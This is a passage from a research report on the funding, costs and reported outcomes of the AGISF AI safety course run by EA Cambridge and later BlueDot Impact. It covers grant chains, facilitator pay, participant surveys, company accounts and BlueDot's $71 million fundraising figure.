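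Listing both grants as funding for EA Cambridge would give a total of $700,000, which is $500,000 too high, because the group had only $200,000 of that money to spend. If all of the $200,000 came from Open Philanthropy, the total counts it twice and includes $300,000 that went to other groups. If it came from the fund's other donors instead, none of Open Philanthropy's $500,000 reached Cambridge.

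The total Cambridge received is the sum of the last payment in each chain, such as the fund's $200,000. It is impossible to determine exactly how much of that $200,000 came from each of the fund's donors, because the fund pooled their donations.

Later grants to the same funders have even less to do with the early course. Open Philanthropy gave the Infrastructure Fund $4,929,000 in September 2022, about a year after the fund's grant to EA Cambridge and three months after BlueDot's first grant. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF, June 2023)* (2023) lists another $11 million for CEA, paid to the Effective Ventures Foundation. By then BlueDot had been running the course for about a year with its own Open Philanthropy funding.

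BlueDot has since started making grants too. Its staff describe quick grants of up to $10,000 for computing power, events and other work on AI safety in *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists about $4 million for BlueDot in a table of funders that also includes Coefficient Giving. If any of that $4 million came from the 2025 general support grant, adding the two funders' figures would count that money twice.

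## What the recipients reported about staff, costs and income

EA Cambridge and BlueDot Impact published far more about who took the course than about what it cost. The best cost figure for the early course is the £800 that the organisers offered each facilitator in early 2022, or about £133 per participant. BlueDot has since published totals for all the money it has raised, which match Open Philanthropy's published grants until about the end of 2025. The latest total, $71 million, is twice the amount of those grants.

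### The summer 2021 course

Erwan expected about 50 people to apply for the summer 2021 round of AGISF. More than 250 did (Erwan gave both 268 and 258 as the number), and EA Cambridge accepted 168 of them. The round had 28 facilitators, five of whom led two groups each. About 120 participants came to at least three-quarters of the discussions.

The running costs that Erwan mentioned were small. EA Cambridge had four paid Zoom accounts, which it also used for other programmes, and a donor Erwan did not name gave it money to send every applicant a free book about AI safety. The organisers arranged one-to-one chats using the free version of Donut, a Slack add-on, which could pair up only 24 of the roughly 200 people on the course. The full version cost $479 a month, which Erwan thought was far too much.

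Erwan gave no total for the round and did not mention a salary, a grant for running the course or pay for the summer's facilitators. The largest cost was probably Erwan's time, which CEA may have been paying for, since it was still funding organisers in Cambridge in 2021.

### What participants did afterwards

EA Cambridge judged the summer course mainly by a survey at the end, which 83 of the 168 participants completed. On average, they put their chance of a career in AI safety at 68%, and said it had been 57.5% before the course. They gave both figures in this survey because Erwan thought people might have exaggerated their interest when applying. That was a sensible worry, but people who have just enjoyed a course may also remember being less keen beforehand than they were.

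The missing answers are a bigger problem, because people who had dropped out or lost interest were probably less likely to fill in the form. If the course made no difference to anyone who didn't answer, the average rise across all 168 participants would be about 5 percentage points instead of 10.5. EA Cambridge also had no comparison group, so it could not tell how many people would have become keener over those months anyway.

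Fifteen of the facilitators filled in a separate survey. On average, they thought 1.5 people in their group were at least 80% likely to go into AI safety. Erwan did not report how many of those people had made up their minds before the course.

BlueDot Impact later reported participants' actual jobs, which are better evidence than intentions. Its 2024 appeal to donors covered people who had taken the technical course in January 2022. When they started, 18 of them (5%) were working on AI safety. By May 2024, 123 (37%) had what BlueDot called "impactful AI safety roles". The percentages imply that BlueDot counted about 330 people.

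The course probably deserves credit for only some of those 105 extra people. Participants who spent several hours a week studying AI safety were probably already thinking about working on it, and interest in the field grew a lot after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. BlueDot also decided itself which roles were impactful, in a document asking for $5 million. A fairer test would have compared participants with similar people who did not get a place. EA Cambridge could have used the applicants it turned away in 2021, since there were at least 90 and Erwan thought many of them were probably good candidates.

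BlueDot Impact called the January 2022 course the second it had ever run, which is right only if the summer 2021 round was the first and the small trial before it is not counted. BlueDot also says that its "first" course, in 2022, had 400 participants. This may be the same January course, with the governance track accounting for the difference between 330 and 400. If so, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC ran it before BlueDot existed.

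### What facilitators cost

For the January to March 2022 round, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC offered facilitators £800 each for about four hours a week over eight weeks, or £25 an hour. Facilitators in the summer round had spent an average of 2.6 hours a week on the course outside the 90-minute discussions, so four hours was a realistic estimate. The organisers expected to be short of knowledgeable facilitators and did not want to lose people who couldn't afford to volunteer.

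The summer round had six participants for every facilitator. At that ratio, £800 per facilitator comes to about £133 a participant. Five facilitators led two groups each, so there were 33 groups of about five people. Paying £800 per group would have cost about £157 a participant. Both figures rely on a ratio from an earlier round and leave out organisers' salaries, software and office costs.

| What the figure covers | Cost per participant |
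|---|---|
| £800 for each facilitator, at the 2021 ratio | £133 |
| £800 for each group, at the 2021 group size | £157 |
| BlueDot's cost per student, 2023 | £1,200 |
| BlueDot's forecast cost per student, 2024 | £550 |

BlueDot's figures, from its 2024 appeal, cover several courses, and BlueDot did not list the costs it had included. Even so, £133 is about a ninth of £1,200, which suggests that facilitators' pay was a small part of the cost of a place on the early course. BlueDot expected the cost per student to fall as it ran courses more often and trained about 3,000 people in 2024, up from 800 in 2023. It also asked donors for $200,000 to $400,000 to put 400 students through a course, or $500 to $1,000 each. The forecast of £550, about $700, is within that range.

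If the January 2022 technical course had 330 participants, it would have needed 55 facilitators at the 2021 ratio, and paying them would have cost £44,000. That is about $55,000 at the exchange rate the organisers used, or a little over a quarter of the $200,000 that the EA Infrastructure Fund gave the company, partly for facilitators. The total would have been higher with the governance track included, and lower if any facilitators declined payment.

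Facilitators could also donate their pay directly to EA Cambridge, in which case their work would have cost it nothing, or to EA Funds, which had probably provided the money.

### The founders' own funding

Jamie Bernardi, who founded BlueDot with Erwan and Will Saunter, had been a machine learning engineer at Audio Analytic, a Cambridge start-up that made sound recognition software. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for the magazine of St John's College, Cambridge, Bernardi (2023) described applying for a research grant and leaving the company. The research was on an algorithm that asks a human for help when it predicts that its actions might cause harm. Bernardi began running the AI safety course in 2021 and planned to continue the research alongside it, but the course soon took over.

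A research grant may therefore have supported some of the early work on AGISF. The funder would probably have listed it under Bernardi's name as research, so a search for grants to EA Cambridge or its course would miss it. Bernardi does not name the funder, state the amount or mention any salary from EA Cambridge.

Bernardi also wrote that BlueDot received a seed grant from "a philanthropic foundation" when it started in August 2022. This was most likely Open Philanthropy's first grant to BlueDot, which Open Philanthropy dates to June 2022.

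### Accounts

Before BlueDot had its own company, its money probably went through Effective Ventures, the charity behind CEA. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) describes BlueDot as a new project of the charity. In this kind of arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, a charity receives a project's grants and is legally responsible for how the project spends them. Effective Ventures is therefore much more likely than Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC to have held BlueDot's first Open Philanthropy grant.

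The trustees state that BlueDot joined in the financial year that ended on 30 June 2022. That would fit a grant made in June 2022, but it could also be a mistake, since the rest of the report is mostly about the following year. They also list CEA and EA Funds as projects, so for a time BlueDot was part of the same legal body as both of EA Cambridge's earlier funders.

Effective Ventures' totals are too broad to show what the course cost. The charity had an income of almost £62 million in the year to June 2023 and spent £58.3 million. BlueDot's first Open Philanthropy grant would have been about 3% of that income. The trustees wrote that most of the charity's funding came from Open Philanthropy, but their report has no separate figure for BlueDot.

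Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC's first accounts run to 30 September 2022, according to Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)*. They cover the whole third round of AGISF. The company filed them under an exemption that lets small companies leave their income out of public accounts and file only a balance sheet. A balance sheet lists what a company owned and owed on one day, so it would not show how much of the $200,000 grant the organisers had spent on AGISF.

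CorpSignals' *Meridian Impact Cic* lists the same company as having ten employees and £2,985,523 in current assets, meaning cash and anything else it expects to turn into cash within a year. These figures come from Meridian's recent accounts, long after the online course had moved to BlueDot, so they don't show how large EA Cambridge was in 2021. CorpSignals, which compiles company records, also warns that its numbers may be inaccurate.

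BlueDot's company accounts do not provide the missing information either, because Companies House's *Filing history for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)* begins in June 2023, more than a year after the third round ended.

### BlueDot's $71 million

In 2026, BlueDot Impact reported total funding of $71 million. Open Philanthropy's published grants add up to $34.6 million at their original values, or $32.1 million after the cut to the August 2024 grant.

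Almost all of the difference is recent. BlueDot Impact put the total it had raised since 2022 at $34 million in a post that probably dates from late 2025, and gave a figure of $35 million in a description from when its headquarters were still in London. The published grants account for nearly all of those totals. The other $36 million or so must have come later and did not fund the early course.

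BlueDot also seems to count the August 2024 grant at its original size. Its history page lists $5 million raised in 2024, which is the amount Open Philanthropy first published for the grant and twice the amount it publishes now. Other donors could have given the rest, but BlueDot probably never updated its figure. If so, it may never have received about $2.5 million of the $71 million.

The original sum was also within $25,000 of the $5 million BlueDot had asked for in its 2024 appeal. BlueDot had hoped to raise that from six to nine donations, the largest more than $2 million, but Open Philanthropy seems to have agreed at first to provide almost all of it.

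BlueDot does not name the donors behind the newer money. It could include a grant from Coefficient Giving that is not yet in the public database. Some of it may also be meant for BlueDot to give out as grants. BlueDot reported in the late 2025 post that it had a $1 million fund for its students' projects and had given out $130,000. By the time it announced the $71 million, it had awarded $12.6 million in grants, about 18% of everything it had raised. Its staff grew from five to 20 over the same period, and it plans to have 50 within a year. BlueDot now offers up to $200,000 to people who want to change careers, start a project or tell the public about the risks of AI.
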